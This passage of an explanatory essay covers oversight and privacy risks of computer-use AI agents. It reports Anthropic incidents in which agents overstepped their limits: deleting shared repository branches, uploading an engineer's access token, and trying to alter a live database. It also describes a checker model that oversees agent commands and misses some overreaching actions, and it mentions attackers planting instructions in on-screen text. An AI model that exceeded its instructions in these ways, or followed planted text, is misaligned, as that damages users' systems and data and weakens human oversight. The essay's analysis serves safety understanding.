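If users approve nearly everything, a second model could do some of the checking. Anthropic built a checker that reads the user's messages and the programming agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

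This design would be harder to use for an agent that works through a screen. The checker can tell what a command to delete a file will do by reading it, but to judge a click 648 pixels across and 108 down, it would have to look at the page, where an attacker may have planted text. Anthropic withholds such material from its checker to protect it from planted instructions.

### Privacy on a shared screen

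An agent that can read a screen can read everything on it, including private messages, bank balances and medical records. Microsoft's Recall feature has the same access because it takes periodic screenshots on certain Windows computers and turns them into a searchable history. Shrivastava writes that Microsoft delayed the release and redesigned parts of the feature after strong objections from security experts and privacy researchers. The new version is off by default, stores encrypted screenshots on the computer, and lets users exclude particular apps and websites.

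Recall takes still pictures rather than video and doesn't operate the computer, but its history is relevant because agents capture the same screens. Local storage would be harder to offer for an agent whose model runs on a company's servers, since each screenshot has to leave the computer before the model can use it.

The more often an agent captures the screen, the more likely it is to record something by accident. An agent that takes a screenshot every 6.5 seconds has a 31% chance of capturing a password that is visible for two seconds, while one that captures a frame every second will always record it. Eight hours at one frame a second also produces 28,800 images, far too many for a user to check before they are sent. Pausing the agent while the user logs in protects the password only if screen capture stops too.

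Excluding certain apps has a similar weakness. A user who blocks the banking app can still receive a bank statement by email. The user also sets these controls, while many of the people affected are those who message the user or appear on camera. Anthropic's computer-use documentation advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data, tell end users about the risks and get their consent, but that consent doesn't cover a colleague whose message appears on the screen.

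With a camera, protecting bystanders can conflict with helping the user. One participant in the ChatGPT study had learned to say at the start that he was blind, because photo-description apps otherwise tended not to describe people, for privacy reasons. A blind person may need to know that someone is standing in the doorway. Describing where the bystander is without identifying them would often be enough, but the camera still sends an image of their face.

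### What incident reports can show

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster inside the company, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than their users intended.

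These agents worked through commands and network tools, so the cases are not evidence about agents that use screens, or about errors such as stale clicks, missed notifications and misread prices. The same is true of any break-in that an agent carries out with commands and network requests. At most, such cases suggest that an agent with a mouse might also go beyond its instructions.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, an agent that works through web pages, did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's complaint was about disclosure rather than a mistaken purchase. The dispute matters for the argument that a screen is a general interface, because an agent may be technically able to use a page whose owner doesn't want it there. Amazon was Comet's fifth most common destination, with 3.5% of agent jobs.

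Even a well-documented accident involving a screen would show only that such an accident can happen. A rate also requires the number of tasks:

incident rate = incidents / tasks attempted

Incident logs rarely include the number of tasks agents attempted, so readers usually can't calculate an error rate from them. Three wrong purchases in 1,000 tasks would be a serious fault, but three in ten million might be fewer than people make themselves. The logs are also incomplete, because some errors are harder to notice or trace to an agent. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a traveller may not discover that an agent booked the wrong day until reaching the airport, and may then blame the airline or themselves.

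Usage records don't show how often agents cause accidents. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls it studied, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, but that figure doesn't show how many were mistakes. To estimate an accident rate for screen use, a company would have to check the results of a random sample of tasks its agents carried out through a screen, including tasks nobody had complained about.
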